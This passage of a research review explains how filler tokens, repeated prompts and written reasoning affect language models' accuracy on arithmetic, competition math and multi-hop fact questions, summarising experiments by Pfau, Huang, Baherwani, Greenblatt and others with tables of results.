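| Repeated inputs and dots | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score 63%. The figures are the best of five runs that varied a lot, so they show what training can achieve rather than its typical result.

### Why the type of written reasoning mattered

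The model needed the half of the 3SUM examples that contained written reasoning to learn to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, using 14 inputs, accuracy stayed at about 71% from all three random starting points, no better than a model without filler. The same architecture could solve the problem with dots, but training on the final answers alone didn't teach it how.

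Training on written pair sums helps a model learn to use filler tokens because each sum depends only on the problem. At the position for inputs three and eight, the model learns to fetch those two inputs and add them without reading any earlier sums. It can therefore do the same addition when a dot replaces the written sum. The examples with dots then only have to teach the later steps to read the result from the dot's vector instead of from a written token.

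Pfau and colleagues also tried a chain of thought closer to how a person might work. It identifies triples that add up to zero in the first digit and checks the remaining digits only for those. This requires fewer checks, but what belongs at each position now depends on earlier results. The fortieth token might be part of a check on inputs two, five and nine in one problem and on different inputs in another, and the model determines which from the tokens already written. When dots replace those tokens, the model would have to work out all the earlier results inside its layers before it could determine what to compute at the fortieth position.

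Models trained on this step-dependent reasoning did no better with dots than without them in eight of nine runs. The model from the ninth run scored over 95% on lists of ten inputs, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it seems to have learned to do mostly without them.

This makes it harder for a language model to learn to use filler tokens from ordinary written reasoning. People usually choose their next step based on the last one, so most worked solutions in training data are probably closer to the step-dependent kind. Pfau and colleagues expected filler use to emerge in large models only if natural text contains enough problems, and enough worked solutions, that split into parallel parts.

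### Replacing the steps a few at a time

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a proof in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that shows how a model can learn to do several levels of dependent steps at filler positions. They study a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model isn't told which. For example, the input might have 16 bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s among a secret set of eight is odd.

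Learning this from answers alone is extremely hard. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16, and a model that uses only seven of the right eight is correct half the time, the same as guessing. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, but here almost no small change does. Earlier theorists had proved that gradient-based training with slightly imprecise gradients does essentially no better than guessing on long inputs, unless it uses more than polynomially many examples or steps.

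Written steps make the problem easy because each step involves only two earlier values. A chain of thought can give the parity of each of four pairs of secret bits, combine those results into two parities of four bits each, and then combine these into the answer, for a total of seven steps. Since 16 bits form only 120 pairs, training can find the right pair for each of the first four steps.

Huang and colleagues then remove the written steps in stages:

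1. All seven steps are visible, and the first layer learns to combine pairs.
2. Zeros replace the four pair parities. The first layer already computes these at the zeros' positions, so the second layer only has to learn to combine them.
3. Zeros replace the two parities of four bits as well, and the third layer learns the last step.

At the end of training, the model sees the bits followed only by padding and gives the answer in a single forward pass. For a secret set of *k* bits, the method needs log₂ *k* layers and log₂ *k* training stages. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the input. An earlier method removed one step at a time, which takes *k* − 1 stages.

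Unlike the pair sums in 3SUM, the steps in this example depend on one another. But they are only three levels deep, each level has its own layer, and each position has the same role in every problem. The step-dependent 3SUM reasoning seems to have lacked this last property.

The proof applies to a greatly simplified transformer. Its attention depends only on positions, its weights are rounded to whole numbers after each update, and a special mask lets each step attend only to the levels below it. That mask gives the model part of the solution in advance. Huang and colleagues' experiments with multi-layer transformers agreed with the theory, but parity is very different from the questions people ask language models.

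Padding may not be necessary for this kind of learning. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then keep solving it as the steps are removed one by one, until it answers directly after the question. Both proofs involve gradually removing the written steps.

### Training a large model on filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler tokens, which help it only in a narrow range of settings. They used reinforcement learning to train it on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. For each problem, the model wrote 32 responses, each with filler followed by an answer. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

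The prompt let the model choose among 17 kinds of filler, such as counting, fruits, colours, digits of pi and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). It also told the model that it could "reason in an encoded manner" through its choice and order of tokens. Filler chosen this way could carry information about the problem, so this test gave the model more ways to benefit from filler than a test with fixed dots would.

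The updates applied only to the answer tokens, so training didn't directly make any filler sequence more or less likely. It could still change what the model computed at the filler positions, because the answer depends on those positions through attention.

The model soon began using some filler sequences far more often than others. Its choices on multiplication settled on NATO words, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps, but on arithmetic they were still changing late in training. The model also produced sequences of its own, including lists of cities and shapes.

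These preferences gave the model little advantage. On multiplication, its pass@8 score (the share of problems it gets right at least once in eight attempts) was about one point higher when it wrote its own filler than when it answered without filler. The training improved pass@8 but hardly changed accuracy on a single attempt, so filler may have just made the eight answers more varied. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model explores several candidate answers at the filler positions, but they have no direct evidence for this.

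After 114 steps of training on multiplication, the model had come to favour NATO words in its own filler, but in tests these words lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. Before training, they had raised it by 2.9 points. Counting was the most useful filler after training, adding 2.0 points.

Meanwhile, the model got much better at multiplication without any filler. Its accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. In a larger test on 10,000 problems after training, the results were:

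| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 73.19% |
| Random numbers supplied in the prompt | 73.62% |
| Random numbers written by the model | 73.30% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. A small benefit from counting is still possible, because a test with this many problems could easily miss a true gain of less than about one point, and the larger test covered only random numbers. But the training clearly didn't produce anything like the 24-point improvement the model made without filler.

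Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, did no better. Baherwani and colleagues collected filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, which benefits from filler, and trained Qwen3-235B on them. They tried both counting and dots as filler. They trained on the whole response or on the answer alone, and used all the arithmetic problems or only those Opus had solved with filler. In every version, Qwen3-235B learned to reproduce the filler and got better at the task, but it improved just as much when it answered without filler.

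It's not surprising that copying failed. Whatever Opus computes over the numbers from 1 to 100 stays in its internal vectors, so a student model that copies the numbers only learns to count. It can learn the steps of a solution by copying them when they are written out.

### Why the training signal is hard to supply

Filler tokens are hard to learn to use because a filler position has no correct output to train on. Training can correct a wrong sum written in a chain of thought, but when a dot's vector contains the wrong sum, the next token is still a dot, and the only feedback comes from the final answer. That feedback doesn't indicate which of the 66 dots should have added which pair. The model also has to learn several steps that only help together. One layer must add the right pair, another must search for the missing input, and the answer position must read the result.

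Written steps solve this by giving each position its own target, but only if each position can have the same role in every example. Someone has to know a parallel solution and write it out in a consistent order. That is easy for 3SUM and parity, but it's unclear what such a solution would look like for a question about law or medicine. Developers can also drop the requirement that the tokens be meaningless. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) does this by training models to reason in abstract tokens, but those tokens are no longer filler.

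Rewarding correct answers may not teach a model to use filler, because the reward is the same whether or not the model needed the filler, and improving its ordinary way of answering may be much easier. A trainer could instead reward the difference between accuracy with and without filler. However, a model could increase that difference by getting worse without filler, much as Goyal and colleagues' model did without its pauses.

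Pretraining with pauses avoids some of these problems because of its scale. Pauses make up 10% of the 200 billion training tokens, which gives the model 20 billion of them, each followed by a real word to predict. Most of those predictions are easy, so the model can start with simple uses of the extra position and build on them. This may be why the same pauses helped so little when they appeared only in fine-tuning.

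Brauer and colleagues nevertheless found that filler improved the performance of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models with no known training on it. Ordinary text may supply a weak version of the training signal. When a model predicts a word badly, training adjusts its computations at every earlier position that the prediction drew on, including commas, line breaks and other tokens that mean little in themselves. A model could therefore learn to do useful computation at these positions, and with enough pretraining this ability might generalize to a row of dots. No experiment described here has tested that explanation.

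## Which language models gain without special training?

In 2023, researchers tested filler tokens on several of the best language models then available and found almost no benefit. By the end of 2025, the stronger models from Anthropic and Google were gaining roughly 3 to 14 percentage points on math problems, with one odd exception. Most of OpenAI's models still gained nothing. As far as outsiders know, no developer had trained these models to use filler.

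### The null results of 2023

Written reasoning usually improves a model's answers, possibly just because it gives the model more tokens to compute over. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by replacing a 175-billion-parameter assistant's written reasoning with rows of dots. The rows ranged in length from zero to that of the longest chain of thought the model had produced in 100 attempts at the same question.

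Adding filler dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight multiple-choice tasks tested, which included algebra, logic, school science and sentence completion. Accuracy fell slightly on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), perhaps because the model had seen few such rows of dots in training.

The result is most informative for AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Written reasoning raised the model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, and dots of the same length added nothing, so the improvement must have come from what the model wrote. On the other seven tasks, written reasoning added less than five points, and on sentence completion it lowered accuracy by almost five. The model already got 96% of the easier science questions right without any reasoning. If written reasoning adds only one or two points on a task, dots have little chance of showing a gain. The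 prompt also contained no solved examples to show the model that an answer could follow a row of dots.

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, did provide solved examples, three per prompt. He had the models write the filler themselves, by counting or reciting the alphabet before they answered. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing on math problems, and they often got the filler wrong, for instance by skipping a number when counting to 20. GPT-4 did all four of his math tasks:

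- On GSM8K, the school math problems that Goyal and colleagues also used, it gained about 10 points.
- When it added lists of 10 to 15 small numbers, the results were noisy, with at most a weak improvement.
- Its results for the greatest common divisor of two numbers were also noisy, with no clear trend.
- It didn't improve at predicting the next term of a quadratic sequence.

The divisor task should have suited filler well, because a model could test a different possible divisor at each filler position in parallel and then pick the largest one that works. GPT-4 showed no clear gain even on this task, which suggests that it hadn't learned to divide up work this way.

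Sachan also ran the older GPT-3 models on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning problems. This time he measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which can reveal improvements too small to change the answer. He still found no benefit, but he came to think he had chosen the wrong tasks, because most of them need steps that depend on one another.

The GSM8K result is unlikely to be noise, since it was highly significant and Greenblatt found it again with a slightly different prompt. But it may be peculiar to GSM8K, because one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had used GSM8K in training GPT-4. When Greenblatt later tested GPT-4 on other math problems, filler changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

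These experiments make it unlikely that the models of 2023 got large, general benefits from filler tokens. They can't rule out gains of two or three points, and they have no bearing on stronger models.

### Greenblatt's two sets of problems

The largest set of results on models without special training comes from Greenblatt's December 2025 study, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. He tested 17 models with both filler and repeats, and four older ones with repeats only.

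He generated 3,000 arithmetic problems at random, and used only 600 of them in some experiments. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where "//" means divide and round down. To solve it, one has to:

1. multiply −35 by 23, which gives −805;
2. divide by 30 and round down, which gives −27;
3. multiply by −68, which gives 1,836;
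4. subtract this from −65, which gives −1,901;
5. subtract that from 77 − −56, or 133, which gives 2,034.

Only the 133 can be worked out separately. The rest is a chain of five steps that the model has to finish before it writes the first digit.

The other set contains 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 are from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the rest are from little-known Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). Claude Opus 4.5 got this right without writing any reasoning when the prompt contained five copies of the problem. With the same prompt format, it failed to correctly count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

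Greenblatt looked for signs that the models had memorized answers to published problems. He rejected three well-known sources of problems because Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of them and did just as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that was solving the problems should do worse on the hard ones. On the 907 problems he chose instead, the accuracy of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 fell smoothly as the estimated difficulty rose. Most of these problems also come from documents that don't print the answer next to the question.

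This check has a weakness, because Opus 4.5 itself estimated the difficulty. Greenblatt thinks most of the problems are probably in the training data and that some memorization could still affect the results. But he generated the arithmetic problems at random, so memorization can't explain the gains on them, which were mostly larger.

He told the model in the prompt that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering." Each of the ten solved examples was a separate exchange, with the same amount of filler as the real question. The kind of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5. It scored 51% on the competition problems after counting to 300, 50% after repeated dots, and 51% after 300 words of lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder Latin).

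### Why it matters that the problems are the same

Opus 4.5 answered 410 of the 907 competition problems correctly without filler (45.2%) and 463 with it (51.0%). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if filler had no effect.

Suppose Greenblatt had used a different set of 907 problems for each condition. One set might happen to be easier than the other, and the uncertainty in the difference would have to allow for this. With *p*₁ = 0.452 and *p*₂ = 0.510, the standard error would be

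√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/907 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/907) ≈ 0.0234,

or 2.34 points. The gain of 5.8 points is about 2.5 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. That would be decent evidence, but someone who compares 17 models on two tasks should expect a result like it now and then by luck.

Greenblatt actually used the same problems in both conditions and compared the results problem by problem, with a paired t-test. His p-value was 4 × 10⁻⁷. Working backwards from it gives approximately these counts:

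| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | 381 | 29 |
| Wrong without filler | 82 | 415 |

Filler made no difference to the result on 796 of the problems, most of which were too easy or too hard for the model. A paired test removes their difficulty from the comparison, leaving the other 111 problems as the evidence. If filler did nothing, a problem whose result changed would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so about 55 should have gone each way. Instead, 82 went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. A split at least this uneven is as unlikely as getting 82 or more heads, or 82 or more tails, in 111 tosses of a fair coin. Pairing also reduces the standard error to 1.15 points, about a fifth of the 5.8-point gain.

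Smaller gains would not have been statistically significant without pairing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 35.1% to 38.0% on the same problems. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.0125, while an unpaired test would give about 0.2, which most researchers would report as no effect.

The uplift is a net figure, since Opus 4.5 solved 29 problems without filler that it got wrong with it. Filler changed the result on about one problem in eight, and nearly three quarters of those changes were improvements.

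### Which models gained

Greenblatt first tried many amounts of filler and repeats, mostly on Anthropic's models, then tested every model with the amounts that seemed to work best. For the competition problems, the filler was counting to 300 and the repeats were five copies of the problem. For the arithmetic problems, they were counting to 100 and ten copies. The table gives accuracy in percent for 12 of the models. Bold marks a significant change in either direction (p < 0.05 in the paired test).

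| Model | Competition: no help | Filler | Repeats | Arithmetic: no help | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | **51.0** | **51.2** | 46.8 | **58.7** | **59.8** |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | **44.0** | **42.3** | 44.0 | **52.2** | **54.7** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 | **38.0** | **39.4** | 36.8 | **42.5** | **42.7** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | **35.5** | **35.3** | 28.3 | **35.0** | **36.7** |
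| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 12.9 | **13.9** | 8.0 | 9.2 | **9.8** |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | **53.3** | **53.7** | 53.2 | **31.8** | **68.3** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | **46.1** | **46.9** | 43.2 | **56.8** | **60.3** |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | **29.1** | **31.0** | 25.0 | 26.2 | **33.3** |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | **13.5** |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | **30.4** | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
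| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | **35.8** | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

(Greenblatt ran the condition without help again for two of the repeat comparisons. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 47.1% on the competition problems, and Haiku 3.5 scored 7.8% on arithmetic.)

The models that gained the most were mostly those that already did well without help, which fits Greenblatt's view that a model needs a certain level of ability. The gains for the larger Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro have such small p-values that they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The filler gains for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 on competition problems are much less certain, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.031. With 34 comparisons between filler and no filler, one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance.

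OpenAI's models are the clearest group without a gain from filler. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 showed no significant gain on either set, and GPT-5.2's only gain from filler was the doubtful one. GPT-5.2 did gain 8 points on arithmetic from repeats, although GPT-5.1 got slightly worse with them.

Gemini 3 Pro is an exception. Counting to 100 cut its accuracy on arithmetic by 21 points, although ten copies of the problem raised it by 15, and counting to 300 helped it on the competition problems. It seems unlikely that the model can use filler for one kind of math while filler badly hurts it on another. A list of numbers straight after an arithmetic expression may instead have disrupted how it read the problem or gave its answer, though nobody has shown this. Baherwani and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen3.5-397B. Its accuracy on multiplication dropped from about 90%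 to almost zero after filler made of words such as animals or colours, because it produced long outputs instead of short answers.

The only evidence that Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit comes from repeating the problem. With five copies, its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% (p = 0.016). The evidence is much stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 20.9% to 26.1%. Greenblatt has no filler results for either model. In his data, the first models to gain clearly from filler itself are from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

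Baherwani and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on arithmetic problems of the same design and got almost the same result as Greenblatt, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 57.0%. The effect is real for that model, but it is small compared with the effect of written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Counting to 300 closed about an eighth of the gap between its accuracy on those problems when answering immediately and its accuracy with reasoning.

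It's also unclear how far the gain extends beyond arithmetic. Filler and repeats helped on word problems that people find hard for reasons other than the arithmetic, but a model may set up such a problem correctly and then make a mistake in the calculation. Greenblatt says his results are "totally consistent" with filler helping only with arithmetic.

### How much filler works best

A little filler provides most of the benefit. These are accuracies in percent after counting to different numbers:

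| Model and problems | None | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Opus 4, competition | 37.0 | 41.1 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| Sonnet 4, competition | 30.2 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 32.6 |
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, arithmetic | 36.8 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 39.2 | – |
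| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 11.0 | – |

On arithmetic, counting to 30 gave Opus 4.5 about 10 of the 12 points it could gain. Most models did best with a count between 100 and 300, and by 1,000 several had lost a good part of the gain. The wrong choice of length doesn't explain every null result, because no amount of filler helped GPT-4.1 on arithmetic, and counting to 1,000 lowered its score by almost five points.

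Accuracy with repeated problems levels off in the same way but doesn't decline as much. Opus 4.5 rose from 46.2% to 55.1% on the full set of arithmetic problems when the prompt contained one extra copy of the problem. It reached 60.4% with ten copies and was still at 59.9% with 40. Forty copies come to well over a thousand tokens, so length alone can't explain why counting to 1,000 hurts accuracy. Perhaps the question is harder to find when a long list of numbers separates it from the answer, whereas the last repeated copy is always right next to the answer.

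### Filler compared with repeats

Filler and repeats work about equally well for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4, but repeats work better for several weaker models. On the competition problems, Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from repeats and an insignificant 1.1 from filler. On arithmetic, GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repeats and 1.2 from filler.

A likely reason is that a model that can't make use of dots may still benefit from the second reading that a repeat allows.

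*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, December 2025) provides more evidence for this. It tested the effect of repeating the entire prompt, including the instructions, on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model answered seven sets of questions, three of them in two different orders, which made 70 comparisons. Repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was a p-value below 0.1, at which chance alone would have produced only three or four wins.

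Repeating the prompt helped most on a task designed to show the benefit of a second reading. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Because the question comes last, the model can use it while processing the names only in the second copy. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, got 21% of these right with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. On multiple-choice questions, repetition also helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it.

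When Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with full stops of the same length and told the models to ignore them, performance did not improve. So the gain in their experiments came from rereading, not from the extra positions. Their models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, neither of which gained significantly from repeats on Greenblatt's problems. Perhaps an arithmetic expression is short and clear enough that these models lose little by reading it only once.

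Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason but, unlike Greenblatt, didn't force them to begin with the answer, a difference he noted when he learned of the paper. Some models could have written a few words of working first, especially on math problems, so the results don't measure what a model can do in a single forward pass. When the models were told to think step by step, the benefit mostly disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

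The effect of repetition seems to depend on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested five models on reading comprehension with one, three or five copies of the question. Some models improved by up to 6%, but there was no significant gain overall. When only the question is repeated, the model doesn't process the passage again after the question.

### Open models on other tasks

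DeepSeek V3 benefits greatly from filler on some problems, although it gained little in Greenblatt's tests. Brauer and colleagues tested it on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, a larger gain than any in Greenblatt's tables. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36% on the same equations.

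Gains were smaller when the question asked for the sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers. DeepSeek V3 improved by only three points, from 21% to 24%, and Kimi K2 by eight. As with Opus 4.5, many answers changed in both directions. Counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but it also turned many from right to wrong. Qwen3 480B, another large open model, gained about four points on a task about letters in names and did not improve on addition.

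One explanation for the difference is that filler helps most with problems just beyond what a model can do at once. DeepSeek V3 got only 17% of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems right, and if most of the others were far too hard for it, a little extra computation wouldn't help. But this can't fully explain the difference, because in the comparison of 13 models by Baherwani and colleagues, the later DeepSeek V3.2 started from 34.5% on similar arithmetic and still gained nothing, although it gained seven points on multiplication.

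Whether Qwen3-235B appears able to use filler depends on the test. Baherwani and colleagues gave it 17 kinds of filler on three tasks, with ten solved examples each time. All 17 helped it count the variables in a piece of code, some helped and others hurt on multiplication, and none helped with arithmetic. Anyone who had tested only arithmetic, with counting numbers as filler, would have concluded that this model can't use filler.

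The 2023 experiments also differed in that Sachan's models had to write the filler themselves. A newer model can still gain under that condition. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to produce its own filler, which it did in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting numbers.

### Do small models gain too?

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that filler can help fairly small models without training, although the other results so far suggest that only large, recent models can use it. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, inserting up to 8,192 spaces, dots, dashes or other characters just before the word "Answer:". The smallest model gained the most, 12.4 points, and they concluded that small models benefit most because they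 have the least computing capacity of their own.

That figure is the best of many combinations of character and length, so it overstates what filler typically does. Results for a fixed choice of 64 spaces are more mixed. MMLU is a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC is a set of school science questions:

| Model | MMLU: no filler | 64 spaces | ARC: no filler | 64 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
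| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 40.6 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.0 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.0 | 67.0 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 78.7 | 78.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 82.5 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 95.1 |

The smallest model clearly improved, and Llama improved a little. Gemma, the second smallest, got worse on both tests. The two largest models hardly changed, but on ARC they had almost no room to improve.

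It isn't clear that SmolLM2 used the spaces to compute anything when its ARC score rose by more than five points with only 16 of them. Jang and colleagues gave the models no solved examples and took the most probable answer letter as the answer. A weak model may favour one letter whatever the question, and a change in the text just before the answer can shift that preference. Including ten solved examples in the prompt, as in Greenblatt's experiments, would make the test more convincing because they would already have shown the model how to answer.

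Very long filler sharply reduced the larger models' accuracy. Llama's MMLU score fell from 65% to 33% with 2,048 spaces and to 26% with 8,192, which is about chance for four-option questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 78% with 2,048 spaces, but it also fell to about chance with 8,192.

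## Do filler tokens help when each step depends on the last?

Most of the gains so far came from math problems, which mix steps that a model can do in parallel with steps that depend on an earlier result. Multi-hop questions, which require more than one fact lookup, or "hop", consist mostly of dependent steps. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, first to find that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then to find that element 86 is radon.

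The number 86 doesn't appear in the question, and a model that has to answer immediately can't write it down, so it has to find the number in one layer and use it in a later layer to recall the element. Filler nearly doubled some models' accuracy on questions like this, even though it can't add layers.

### Memorized answers and shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model made both hops. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. If a page in the training data answers this question, the model may have memorized the answer. Training data is so large that researchers can't reliably find and remove such pages.

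The model may also take a shortcut. Yoko Ono's name often appears in text about "Imagine", so a model could go straight from the song to her without identifying the performer. Either way, the model would get credit on a test for reasoning it didn't do.

### Newly taught facts

To rule out both problems, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 couples and their birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written reasoning. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 couples.

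All four models had learned the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The failure is probably not due to a lack of layers, since Llama 3 8B has 32 and the question needs only two lookups. It is more likely that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of Michelle Obama's birth year, but this doesn't seem to explain the failure either. If the order were random, it would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. The model also failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces.

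They suspect that the vector a model produces when it recalls the first fact is a poor starting point for looking up the second. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that is good for writing the word "Hay", but that vector may not be good for looking up something else about her. Written reasoning avoids the problem because "Hay" enters the next forward pass as an ordinary token.

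The failure was specific to pairs of new facts taught separately. In another experiment, Llama learned a new fact about a fictional person, such as that her favourite programming language is Scala, and then answered a question about Scala itself. It got about 20% of these questions right without written reasoning. Nobody could have written about these people before, so Llama must have combined the facts itself. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so some of its mistakes came from missing knowledge. Llama could also combine two new facts when they appeared together in one training document or in the prompt.

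So a model can make two hops in a single forward pass, but not reliably. Tests with invented facts can understate how well it does this with ordinary knowledge. None of these experiments used filler tokens.

### Greenblatt's chains of real facts

In January 2026, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested filler on chains of real facts. He tried to prevent memorization and shortcuts by linking facts that have little to do with one another. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an atomic number, an age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number then leads to a chemical element, an award winner or the state that joined the union in that position. For example:

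1. The atomic number of magnesium is 12.
2. The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 + 12 was Gerhart Hauptmann.
3. Hauptmann was born on the 15th of the month.
4. Element 15 is phosphorus.

A two-hop question would ask for the prizewinner, a three-hop question for the day and a four-hop question for the element.

Every type of question has enough possible answers that a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt applied the same rule to the intermediate results. He also avoided phrases that practically work as names. For example, "17th US president" appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may recognize him without a real lookup, which would make a two-hop question closer to a one-hop question.

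Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Its failures without written reasoning therefore can't come from missing knowledge. These are the accuracies in percent of the two strongest models when they had to answer at once, with and without counting to 300:

| Model | Two hops: no filler | Filler | Three hops: no filler | Filler |
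|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Filler raised Opus 4's score on two-hop questions by 14 points, twice its gain on competition math. Its three-hop score differed by two points with filler, which doesn't mean much because guessing could achieve similar scores. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, even with filler. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly.

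Repeating the problem worked about as well as adding filler tokens. For the models other than Gemini, two-hop accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more repeats or more filler.

Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 is newer and stronger at math. One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and suggested it may be a smaller model. Smaller models tend to know fewer obscure facts, but Opus 4.5 knew nearly all the facts needed here, so the difference would have to be in how easily it can recall them in the middle of a chain.

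Another of Greenblatt's results suggests that ease of recall matters a lot. When he used only two-hop questions about facts he thought were better known, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31% to 52%, although the number of hops was the same. But Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that this is because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set leaves out.

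### The problem of stopping Gemini from reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning. Greenblatt accessed it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and prefilled each reply. He also put 20 solved examples in the prompt, because this made Gemini reason much less often. He counted any response that still included reasoning as wrong.

This method could inflate Gemini's scores if the model sometimes reasoned in writing but OpenRouter didn't return that text. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's poor results on four-hop questions are evidence against hidden written reasoning, which should have made those questions easy. He also limited each response to 20 tokens, which left little room to reason, and raising the limit hardly changed the results.

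Gemini's measured uplift could also be wrong, because Gemini reasons much more often with some amounts of filler or repeats than with others. Greenblatt left it out of his charts of accuracy against amount of filler for this reason. Answers with reasoning count as wrong, so if Gemini reasoned more often without filler, filler would look more useful than it is. Greenblatt doesn't report how often Gemini reasoned in the main comparison. Opus 4 accepts a prefilled "Answer:" and doesn't have this problem, so its gain on two-hop questions is cleaner evidence.

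### Adding facts instead of chaining them

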